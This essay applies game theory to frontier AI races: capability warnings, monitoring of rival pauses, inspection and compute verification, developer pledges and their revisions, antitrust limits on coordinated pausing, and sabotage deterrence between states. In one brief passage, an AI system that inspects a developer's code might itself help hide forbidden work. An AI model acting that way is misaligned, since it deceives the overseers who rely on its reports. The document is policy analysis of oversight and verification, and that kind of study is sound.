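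Suppose that 70 per cent of developers with such evidence are advanced, and that the rival gains by speeding up if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the developer is advanced. If all these developers published, the rival would always speed up. But advanced developers lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they are less likely than the others to publish. In equilibrium, exactly half the published warnings come from advanced developers, and the rival speeds up after only some of the warnings.

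For example, suppose publishing is worth 3 to a developer before costs, which are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. Being chased lowers an advanced developer's payoff by 6 and any other developer's by 2. The rival then speeds up after one warning in three. If a subsidy raises the reward for publishing from 3 to 6, the number of warnings doubles and the rival speeds up after two in three, so the race accelerates four times as often. A regulator that only counted the warnings and checked their accuracy would judge the subsidy a complete success.

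Developers can still have good reason to warn others about dangers. Ding proves that public warnings reduce the risk of an accident on balance if a developer's only reason to publish is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. Such a developer will publish only when the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. A subsidy removes this guarantee, because a developer may then publish for the money. A confidential channel to a smaller group of defenders also helps, because it makes the rival much less likely to speed up after each public warning.

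There is little evidence yet on how strongly rivals react. OpenAI expanded its own access programme for security workers soon after Anthropic's announcement, but the programme dated from February, and Ding acknowledges that public records cannot show whether the announcement caused the expansion. OpenAI has also reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, but those rumours came with no warning of danger.

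### Seeing a rival stop

An agreement to stop depends on each side learning that the other has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger ends once both have stopped. A firm that stops keeps the profits from what it has built, but those profits shrink if its rival carries on.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends between two points. The lower is where a firm would stop if its rival had stayed at its starting level of technology. The upper is where a firm would stop if it wrongly assumed that its rival would advance no further. In one of the paper's examples, a unit of development raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.3 by enlarging the market, and at a further 0.5 by taking customers from an equally advanced rival. The upper point comes after 3.5 units of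 development, when the disaster rate has risen from 0.2 to 0.8, the sum of these two gains. The lower point comes after 1.9 units, when the disaster rate is 0.43. Competition can therefore push the firms to nearly twice the disaster rate that a firm with no serious rival would accept.

They go no further because, at the upper point, a firm that sees its rival stop will stop too. Both firms know that either of them can end the race by stopping.

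This reasoning is weaker when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. In another example, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 with its own technology and shrinks at 0.25 with its rival's, the disaster rate is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. For each unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 and racing forever is worth 1.2. But a firm that stops first loses customers and still faces the risk of disaster until its rival notices and stops too. If this monitoring lag averages more than 15 units of time, stopping first is worth less than racing, and an endless race is an equilibrium.

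With a shorter lag, the race does end, but each firm would prefer to stop second. At an average lag of 1, a firm gets 4.7 if it stops first, but 6.9 if its rival has just stopped and it will stop when it finds out. Each firm therefore holds out, hoping the other will stop first. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, and it takes the technology past the upper point. Fudenberg and Koh show that when monitoring is fast, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the lag.

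So far, each firm has been sure that its rival will respond to news. But a firm may fear that its rival will never stop, whatever it learns. The level of trust is the chance that the rival is responsive. The paper's formulas give two thresholds for the same example.

| Average lag | Endless race is certain below a trust of | Endless race is no longer an equilibrium above a trust of |
|---|---|---|
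| 3.3 | 7.3% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 7.9% |

Below the first threshold, no firm ever stops. Between the two thresholds, the firms may stop together at once or race forever, depending on what each expects. Above the second, a firm does better by stopping first if its rival seems likely to hold out. Two responsive firms may still fail to stop, but the chance is small, at below 1 per cent with a lag of 0.5 and a trust of 50 per cent.

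The table shows how faster detection can do harm before it does good. If trust is 8.3 per cent, the firms can agree to stop together at a lag of 3.3 but not at a lag of 2. At the shorter lag, checking has so little downside that each firm would rather keep developing for a while to confirm that the other has really stopped. The lag has to fall below about 0.56 before stopping first is worthwhile and an endless race is ruled out.

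Better monitoring therefore does not always help, but in the example faster detection does harm only when trust is between about 7 and 12 per cent. These thresholds are low because the disaster rate is so high that stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. At a disaster rate of 0.6 and a lag of 2, the firms would need trust of 38 per cent. The model also has no false alarms, and a firm that stops can never start again.

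### The inspection game

Governments need not wait for news to reach them, because they can send inspectors. Suppose cheating on an agreement gains a developer G. If the inspectors catch it, it loses that gain and pays a penalty F. When the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth (1 − d)G − dF on average, so it does not pay once

d ≥ G / (G + F).

If G is 10 and F is 40, the inspectors need only a 20 per cent chance of catching the cheat. If a visit uncovers cheating half the time, they must visit with 40 per cent probability. But a state about to win a decisive advantage may have little to fear from a penalty. If F is 1 and G is still 10, the inspectors need a 91 per cent chance of catching it.

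Rivals also have to detect a breach early enough to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models verified restraint between two countries, defines the time available for a response as the time needed to catch up minus the delay in putting the response into effect. If catching up takes a year and a response takes three months to arrange, nine months are available, so a breach that stays hidden for ten months has in effect gone undetected.

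The formula treats the chance of detection as fixed, but inspectors choose whether to inspect. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, analysed crime as a game between criminals and the police. Suppose an inspection always uncovers cheating and costs the inspector 2, and catching a cheat is worth 20 to the inspector. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the chance of cheating is at least 2/20, or 10 per cent. If developers never cheated, the inspector would stop inspecting, and developers would start to cheat. If the inspector always inspected, developers would stop cheating, and the inspector would have no reason to inspect. In the only equilibrium, developers cheat 10 per cent of the time and the inspector inspects 20 per cent of the time.

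If the penalty rises from 40 to 90, developers are indifferent about cheating when the inspection rate is 10/(10 + 90), or 10 per cent, so inspections fall by half. Cheating stays at 10 per cent because that rate depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the rate of cheating.

The result no longer holds if the inspector can commit in advance to how often it will inspect. An inspector that has to inspect slightly more than 20 per cent of the time, whatever it expects to find, deters cheating altogether at the original penalty. With a higher penalty, it can inspect less often and still deter cheating. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) also questions the result, using evolutionary game theory, in which players adapt their behaviour instead of calculating an equilibrium. In practice, a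 treaty needs a fixed schedule and budget for inspections as well as heavy penalties, because a government that has found nothing for years will be tempted to cut inspections to save money.

Existing inspection systems differ on this point. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, which is close to a commitment (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). The Chemical Weapons Convention instead lets its members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, and none has ever done so. Perhaps none saw enough cause, but Tsebelis's inspector would also hold back if the demand were politically damaging to make.

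### What inspectors could find

For AI, the chance of detecting a cheat depends on what the cheat has to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into keeping known chips within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. New chips are fairly easy to follow because a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines for producing them. Existing chips are harder to follow. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work.

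Satellites can usually spot a data centre with the power of 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), because it needs large cooling equipment on an unusually small site. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the facility fits in a 12-metre container. The satellite estimate relies on a single analysis, whose classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state deliberately hiding a site may avoid detection even at 10,000 chips or more.

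Whether small sites matter depends on the limit in the agreement. Four of the eight proposals that the two authors review set a ceiling on the computation in a training run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each hidden chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a breach would take about this long:

| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
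| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

A site that satellites would probably miss could therefore break the strictest limit within a month, but could not come close to the loosest. The loosest limit would become inadequate over time, because better algorithms steadily reduce the computation a dangerous model needs. Research is even harder to police. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has helped draft a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, cites an estimate that about half the new methods in two leading models came from experiments on fewer than eight H100s. Nobody could find every cluster that small, although researchers usually need far more computing power to learn whether a method works at full scale.

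Inspectors can check a training run that a developer has declared by repeating some of its steps. The developer saves the model's state at intervals and records the data used, so that the inspectors can see whether their results match. If 5 per cent of the steps are false, repeating five steps chosen at random has a 23 per cent chance of exposing at least one, which would be enough to deter cheating in the example with a penalty of 40. Cryptographic proofs would give stronger guarantees, but according to *OVIG* (2026) they still require a lot of computation and are hard to use for large models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a separate processor, sealed beside the AI chip, that would keep a record of its work and destroy its own secret keys if anyone opened the case.

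Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips draw
- protected and rewarded whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

Several weak layers can add up to a strong one. If each of the six had a 10 per cent chance of exposing a breach and they failed independently, together they would have a 47 per cent chance. But a government that could keep its staff loyal would weaken the last three layers at once, so the real figure could be much lower. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to get round the first three until engineers solve a long list of problems. Whistleblower schemes are closer to ready. The US Securities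 and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. Scher suggests also offering asylum to AI whistleblowers and their families.

Verification can also reveal a developer's capabilities, and that knowledge is dangerous among close rivals in a decisive race. Many of the proposals therefore try to check compliance without exposing models, data or code. Scher suggests, for example, that an AI system could read all of a developer's research code and report only whether it found a breach. Each side would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the system and that it was not helping to hide forbidden work.

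## How developers can make promises to each other credible

Inspection can reveal that a developer has broken a promise to slow down, but rivals will believe the promise only if they expect the developer not to gain from breaking it. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models this problem with two firms that each choose when to release an AI system. Longer development makes the system better and less harmful, but delay is costly. In the paper's main example, the first firm to release takes 70 per cent of the market and the second 30.

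A firm without a rival would release at time 2.40. With a rival, each firm wants to release just before the other, so the first release happens at 0.38 instead, when releasing first earns no more than releasing second. Each firm then earns about 0.21. If both waited until 2.40 and split the market, each would earn 0.36. Qi has both firms releasing at 0.38, but by the paper's formulas, a firm that expected its rival to release then would earn more by waiting until 2.40, so only one should release early.

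Both firms would promise to wait, but a firm that releases just before 2.40 takes 70 per cent of the market instead of half, which raises its profit from 0.36 to 0.50. Qi concludes that firms ignore unenforced promises but can both benefit from enforceable ones. In the example, the penalty needed to deter a breach has to exceed 0.14, or 40 per cent of the profit from keeping the promise. If the first firm to release took 90 per cent of the market, the penalty would have to exceed 80 per cent of that profit.

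### Four devices

Developers can commit themselves through a unilateral pledge, a conditional pledge, a pledge that binds only once enough others have signed, or a law. Suppose there are five developers, and a developer that slows down for a year gives up 5 units of payoff but provides 2 units to each of the five, including itself.

| Number that slow down | Payoff to each that slows down | Payoff to each that races |
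|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | – |

A developer gets 3 more by racing than by slowing down, whatever the others do, so this is a five-player prisoner's dilemma. A developer will keep a unilateral pledge to slow down only if breaking it would bring a penalty greater than 3, perhaps because customers or staff would leave.

A conditional pledge is a promise to slow down if the others do, so a developer that makes one gives up nothing if the others refuse. But if all five developers make this pledge and each waits for the others to start, they can all keep racing without breaking their word. The pledge also needs enforcement, since a developer whose rivals have all slowed down gets 8 by racing and 5 by slowing down. If the others would respond to a breach by racing permanently, the pledge works like the grim trigger. With one round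 a year, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.375 for the pledge to hold if rivals discover a breach before the next round, and at least 0.61 if they take two rounds.

A threshold pledge, which binds only once enough developers have signed, removes the risk of signing first. Suppose all five developers must sign. A developer that signs while another refuses loses nothing, because the pledge never takes effect. If the other four have signed, signing yields 5 and refusing yields 0. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, and sometimes better.

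If four signatures are enough, a developer that expects the other four to sign does better to refuse, since it gets 8 instead of 5. In any equilibrium where the pledge takes effect and no developer randomizes, exactly four sign and get 3 each, so each developer would rather be the one that refuses. If they can't settle which one that will be, each may decide at random whether to sign. In that equilibrium, each signs with a probability of 80 per cent, the pledge fails 26 per cent of the time, and each developer's expected payoff is about 3.3.

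This seems to be an argument for requiring everyone to sign, but the economist Scott Barrett's work on environmental treaties, including *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), shows why that is difficult. Many treaties come into force only after a minimum number of countries ratify them. A high minimum puts pressure on a country to ratify only if it believes the others would really abandon the treaty without its participation.

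In the example, if one developer refuses to sign, the other four get 3 each by going ahead and 0 by giving up, so they have good reason to lower the threshold. A second developer can then leave, because the remaining three would still get 1 each by going ahead. A third can't leave safely, because the remaining two would get −1 each by going ahead and so would give up. Three developers will therefore probably slow down while two race. Barrett found that a treaty without outside enforcement attracts many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation.

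The threat to abandon a pledge is credible when every developer is essential to it. Suppose slowing down is worth 10 to each developer if all five do it, and nothing otherwise. If four developers slowed down without the fifth, they would lose 5 each, so one refusal would end the pledge, and nobody would gain by cheating after signing. Frontier developers may be close to this situation if, as in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, the risk depends only on the most advanced technology.

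A law doesn't need developers' agreement to bind them. A fine above 3 for racing makes slowing down each developer's best choice whatever the others do. But governments can also reverse their policies. Qi gives the example of President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on their largest models. The next administration revoked it on 20 January 2025. National law also doesn't bind developers abroad. If one of the five developers is abroad and races, it gets 8 while the other four get 3 each.

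### Anthropic's pledge and its revision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a unilateral pledge. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

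The pledge worked while the safeguards it required were manageable. In a review of the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 at a reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. Safeguards for more capable models would be much harder to implement. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found that security against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

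On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Qi quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone".

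Kaplan's claim is stronger than the models support. In the example with five developers, one that slows down alone hurts itself but gives each of the others a benefit of 2. In Gan's model, the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent when one of three developers holds back. But neither model includes Anthropic's main reason, which is that a careful developer that falls behind can do less safety research and has less influence. This is a good reason only if Anthropic is more careful than the developers that would overtake it, which every developer is inclined to believe about itself.

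Qi calls the revision "a direct empirical confirmation" that voluntary commitments fail under competitive pressure. But it is only one case, and Anthropic also gave other reasons, namely that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and that governments had been slow to act. The company also said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before it was tested. Still, the revision shows that a pledge is weak if its maker can rewrite it. Changes need only the approval of Anthropic's board, in consultation with a trust that helps to oversee the company. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, though most of the later changes were small.

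The current policy replaces the old promise with three conditional ones. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop waiting once it no longer has a significant lead.
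- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will match their precautions and delay until it has done so.
- If a rival adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could afford too, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The promise to match careful rivals resembles a threshold pledge that takes effect only if everyone signs, because a single careless rival releases Anthropic from it. None of the three promises requires a delay when rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless, which is when the temptation to race is greatest. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in such cases. Anthropic itself judges whether each condition holds, and acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure, so a rival would find it hard to prove a breach.

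### The September calls and the White House Accord

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Such statements are not binding, so they should not change what developers do in a prisoner's dilemma. They can also lack credibility in a stag hunt. Suppose racing yields 2 against a rival that slows down and 1 against a rival that races. A developer that intends to race is then better off if its rival slows down, so it has a reason to say that it will slow down too. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this general point in 1990.

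A developer can earn more trust by letting outsiders check its conduct. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic opened its safety practices to evaluators. This access does not slow development, but it could make a later promise to slow down easier to check if the evaluators are free to report what they find.

President Trump and the leaders of five AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the accord asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

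- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

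The accord is a set of identical unilateral pledges. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its declaration that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". No company's duties depend on what the others do. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalty for a breach. Each company's auditors report to its own board, so rivals may not learn of a failure.

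If the models are right, companies will keep the parts of the accord that are cheap or that customers reward, but the accord would not slow development even if the companies added a promise to advance at a common pace. In Gan's model, such a promise would not hold. If three developers were moving at the pace that is best for them together, one that sped up enough to finish a month early would gain about 2.75 per cent and lose only about 0.08 per cent from its share of the added hazard.

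The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord mentions that laws might follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

### The proposals of November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require developers to assess risks and submit to outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

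A law of this kind would bind every American frontier developer at once, so none of them would have to trust the others to sign. The plan would also put evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The evaluators could discover hidden progress sooner, which would make cheating less advantageous.

The wait would slow progress more as AI speeds up research. If a developer produces a much stronger model every nine months, a three-month wait before each new cycle cuts the pace by a quarter. If AI shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait would cut the pace by three quarters. These figures assume that work on the next model stops during the wait. Researchers could continue with the help of older models, so the real effect would be smaller.

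Qi argues that mandatory waits can backfire, but this does not follow from the paper's own payoffs. The argument is that if a regulator freezes a model during its review, firms will submit models earlier to keep the same release date, and so release worse ones. But a wait of fixed length reduces the value of going first and of going second by the same proportion, so firms would submit the same model at the same time and release it later. Amodei's wait also restricts what a developer does with the model, and need not stop the developer from improving the model's safeguards.

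According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This would be a conditional pledge, or a threshold pledge if it took effect only once a set number of developers had joined.

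Such a pledge requires a measure of model ability that everyone can check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also said a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

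A measure that is easy to game lowers the chance of detecting a breach. If the measure reveals only one breach in ten, and a developer that cheats keeps what it gained, the penalty has to be more than ten times that gain to deter cheating. The shift to reinforcement learning is a harder problem, because a developer could make its models more capable without breaching the limit, and no penalty would apply. A workable agreement would probably need several measures, including tests of what models can do.

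### Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

A joint promise to slow down may also be illegal. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines this problem using coordinated pausing, a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. Under this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate the danger and resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

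Under this scheme, a developer that reports a danger does not fall behind rivals with similar models. But a less advanced developer, whose models are not yet similar, could catch up during the pause. The leading developer would still have a reason to hide a failed test, which is an argument for having an outside auditor run the tests.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. A mutual promise to pause developing or releasing products looks much like an agreement to limit output. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how developers arrange the pause.

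| Arrangement | Device | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Unilateral pledge | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a pausing agreement | Conditional pledge | High, because a court might condemn it outright |
| Each developer contracts separately with a shared auditor, which triggers pauses | Conditional pledge through a third party | Lower, but one developer's failed test still stops another's work |
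| A statute requires developers to stop at specified thresholds | Law | Largely none |

The features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, are also evidence of an unlawful agreement. A cartel faces the same commitment problem, because its members profit from joint restraint but each could profit more by cheating. In Qi's example, a credible promise to wait raises each firm's profit by two thirds, so a court could not tell from the firms' incentives alone whether they paused to protect the public or to make more money.

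Arguing that the pause is for safety might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might treat catastrophic AI risks more sympathetically, because they fall mainly on people who are not the companies' customers. But a company would still face years of litigation and might have to pay three times the damages. A promise by the federal government not to sue would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

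Developers could instead slow down without an agreement. Each would watch the others and speed up again if they did, like the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. This carries less legal risk, although a court might infer an agreement if several companies publicly offered to pause on the same condition and then paused. The White House Accord largely avoids this problem because it contains nothing about speed.

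Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. That guidance could at least set out when a court should weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it outright.

### Who gains from common rules

Critics say the companies asking for rules want to protect themselves from competition. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry would be shaping regulation for its own benefit. A rule that slows every developer equally keeps the leader in front, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

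The example with five developers shows why companies might want common rules even if they gained no advantage over one another. If a law makes all five slow down, each gets 5 instead of 0, which none could have achieved alone. Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, although a rule that merely preserved Anthropic's lead would have hurt their companies. Their support is evidence that the benefits would extend beyond the leader, but it provides little evidence about newcomers, since OpenAI and xAI are also established companies.

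The same law can reduce a shared danger and keep out competitors. Suppose it also imposes a fixed compliance cost of 3. Each of the five large developers still gains 2 after paying it. A smaller developer with half as much at stake gains only 2.5 from the slowdown and pays the same 3, so it loses 0.5. The large developers may sincerely want the slowdown, but they also benefit if the smaller one gives up.

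A rule's details are therefore better evidence than its supporters' motives. A limit on how quickly the strongest models can help build their successors mainly restricts the leading companies, whereas expensive paperwork for every developer favours large ones. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs. Any exemption for them would have to depend on how dangerous a developer's models are as well as on its size, because a small company with a very capable model could undermine the others' restraint.

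Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. This objection is stronger against the White House Accord, which leaves enforcement to the companies, than against a law with independent evaluators and penalties. But it would also apply to the law if the companies chose the evaluators or wrote the tests.

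## Deterrence and treaties between states

A court can make a company pay damages for breaking a contract, but no court has that power over the United States or China. An agreement between them therefore lasts only while each gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. Unlike companies, states can also use force against a rival's data centres.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain sole control of superintelligence. It might corrupt a training run or destroy a data centre. Each state would expect this and so would not try to dominate the others. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

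The argument can be modelled as a game with three moves. A leader decides whether to make a bid for superintelligence. If it does, its rival decides whether to sabotage the project. After any sabotage, the leader decides whether to retaliate. In the earlier example with a 5 per cent risk of disaster, a side that built alone had an expected payoff of 5 and its rival −14. Suppose also that successful sabotage lowers the leader's payoff by 2 and the rival's by 1, and that retaliation starts a war.

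| Outcome | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| The leader holds back | 0 | 0 |
| The leader bids and the rival does nothing | 5 | −14 |
| The rival stops the bid and the leader accepts this | −2 | −1 |
| The rival stops the bid and the leader retaliates | −30 | −50 |

After an attack, the leader would rather lose 2 than 30, so it does not retaliate. The rival would rather lose 1 than 14, so it attacks if the leader bids. The leader foresees this and does not bid, so no sabotage takes place.

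For this to work, the rival must see the bid in time, its sabotage must succeed, sabotage must cost it less than losing, and the leader must not retaliate. The rival need not be certain to notice or stop the bid. If p is the chance that it does both, bidding is worth 5(1 − p) − 2p to the leader, which is negative when p is above 71 per cent. If the rival notices 80 per cent of bids and stops 80 per cent of the ones it notices, it stops only 64 per cent overall, so the leader would go ahead.

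If the leader itself saw a 20 per cent risk of disaster, its expected payoff from building alone would be −10, and it would not need to be deterred. MAIM matters when the leader sees less risk in its project than its rival sees in that project.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan notes that a state that waits in a nuclear standoff is safe as long as it can strike back. Striking first is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/π, where I is the attacker's loss from launching the strike, D is its loss from retaliation and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal. With I at 10, D at 500 and π at 0.1, the prize would have to exceed 4,600. In Tan's model of an AI race, by contrast, the loser cannot strike back, so MAIM requires the rival to act before the leader wins. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this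 difference and describe MAIM as pre-emption, not retaliation.

### Seeing the bid in time

AI improves in small steps, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask at which step China would attack if the United States approached superintelligence gradually. David Abecassis adds, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), that even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and foreign spies know less than they do. He also finds the proposal circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make states open their projects to inspection, but a state needs to see into its rivals' projects before it can make the threat.

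Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI research run without people, in which large numbers of AIs design the next generation, is a usable red line. They say most projections have this process taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

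That precedent is weaker than it looks. Both sides would notice a blackout, but a rival state could miss the change from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them, because it happens inside a laboratory and probably gradually.

A vague line also makes mistaken attacks more likely. Suppose the rival sees suspicious activity that may or may not be a bid. If it does nothing, its expected loss is 14 times the chance that the activity is a bid. If sabotage lowers the rival's payoff by 1 and never leads to retaliation, the rival does better to attack once that chance is above 7 per cent, so it would attack many harmless projects. This weakens deterrence, because a leader that expects attacks anyway gains less by holding back. If a leader that held back still faced a 50 per cent chance of losing 2 to sabotage, p would have to exceed 86 per cent, instead of 71, to deter a bid.

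In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a warning he made earlier with two RAND colleagues about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information would make states attack too early with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for talks, inspection and gradual escalation would reduce the danger. They defend those proposals fairly, but in doing so they concede that the threat of sabotage is not stable by itself.

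### Whether sabotage would stop a bid

Critics doubt that sabotage could do more than delay AI development. Developers can restore a version of the model saved before the attack. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which considers deterrence promising, also expects it to slow AI progress without halting it permanently.

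Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. They don't expect MAIM to last for ever, but it would have to hold for some years, until states could move to a system they can verify. Even that is demanding, because if sabotage had an 80 per cent chance of holding off a bid in each year, it would have a 51 per cent chance of doing so for three years and a 33 per cent chance for five.

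Mazarr and his colleagues also pointed out that a state ends up in much the same position whether it gives up its project or loses it to sabotage. In the game, this makes the leader's loss from sabotage very small. If that loss were 0.5 instead of 2, p would have to exceed 91 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that even a determined leader would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might choose less provocative methods.

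The rival could raise the leader's loss by threatening targets unrelated to AI. With a loss of 20, a p of just over 20 per cent would be enough. But MIRI warns that such punishment carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

### The risk of retaliation

A rival will accept more danger if losing would be worse. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination. They estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States, and think it might steal the leading models or keep its nuclear weapons safe from attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that once AI does all the research, a lead of a few months could become overwhelming, and that a loss of control over AI would threaten even the leader's allies.

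If r is the chance of retaliation, sabotage is worth −1 − 49r to the rival. A rival that expects −14 from doing nothing will sabotage the leader if the chance of retaliation is below 27 per cent. But a rival that is only slightly behind can also race, which was worth −4.5 to each side in the earlier example, so it will sabotage the leader only if the chance of retaliation is below 7 per cent. The threat of sabotage is therefore weakest as a deterrent when the rival is close behind the leader.

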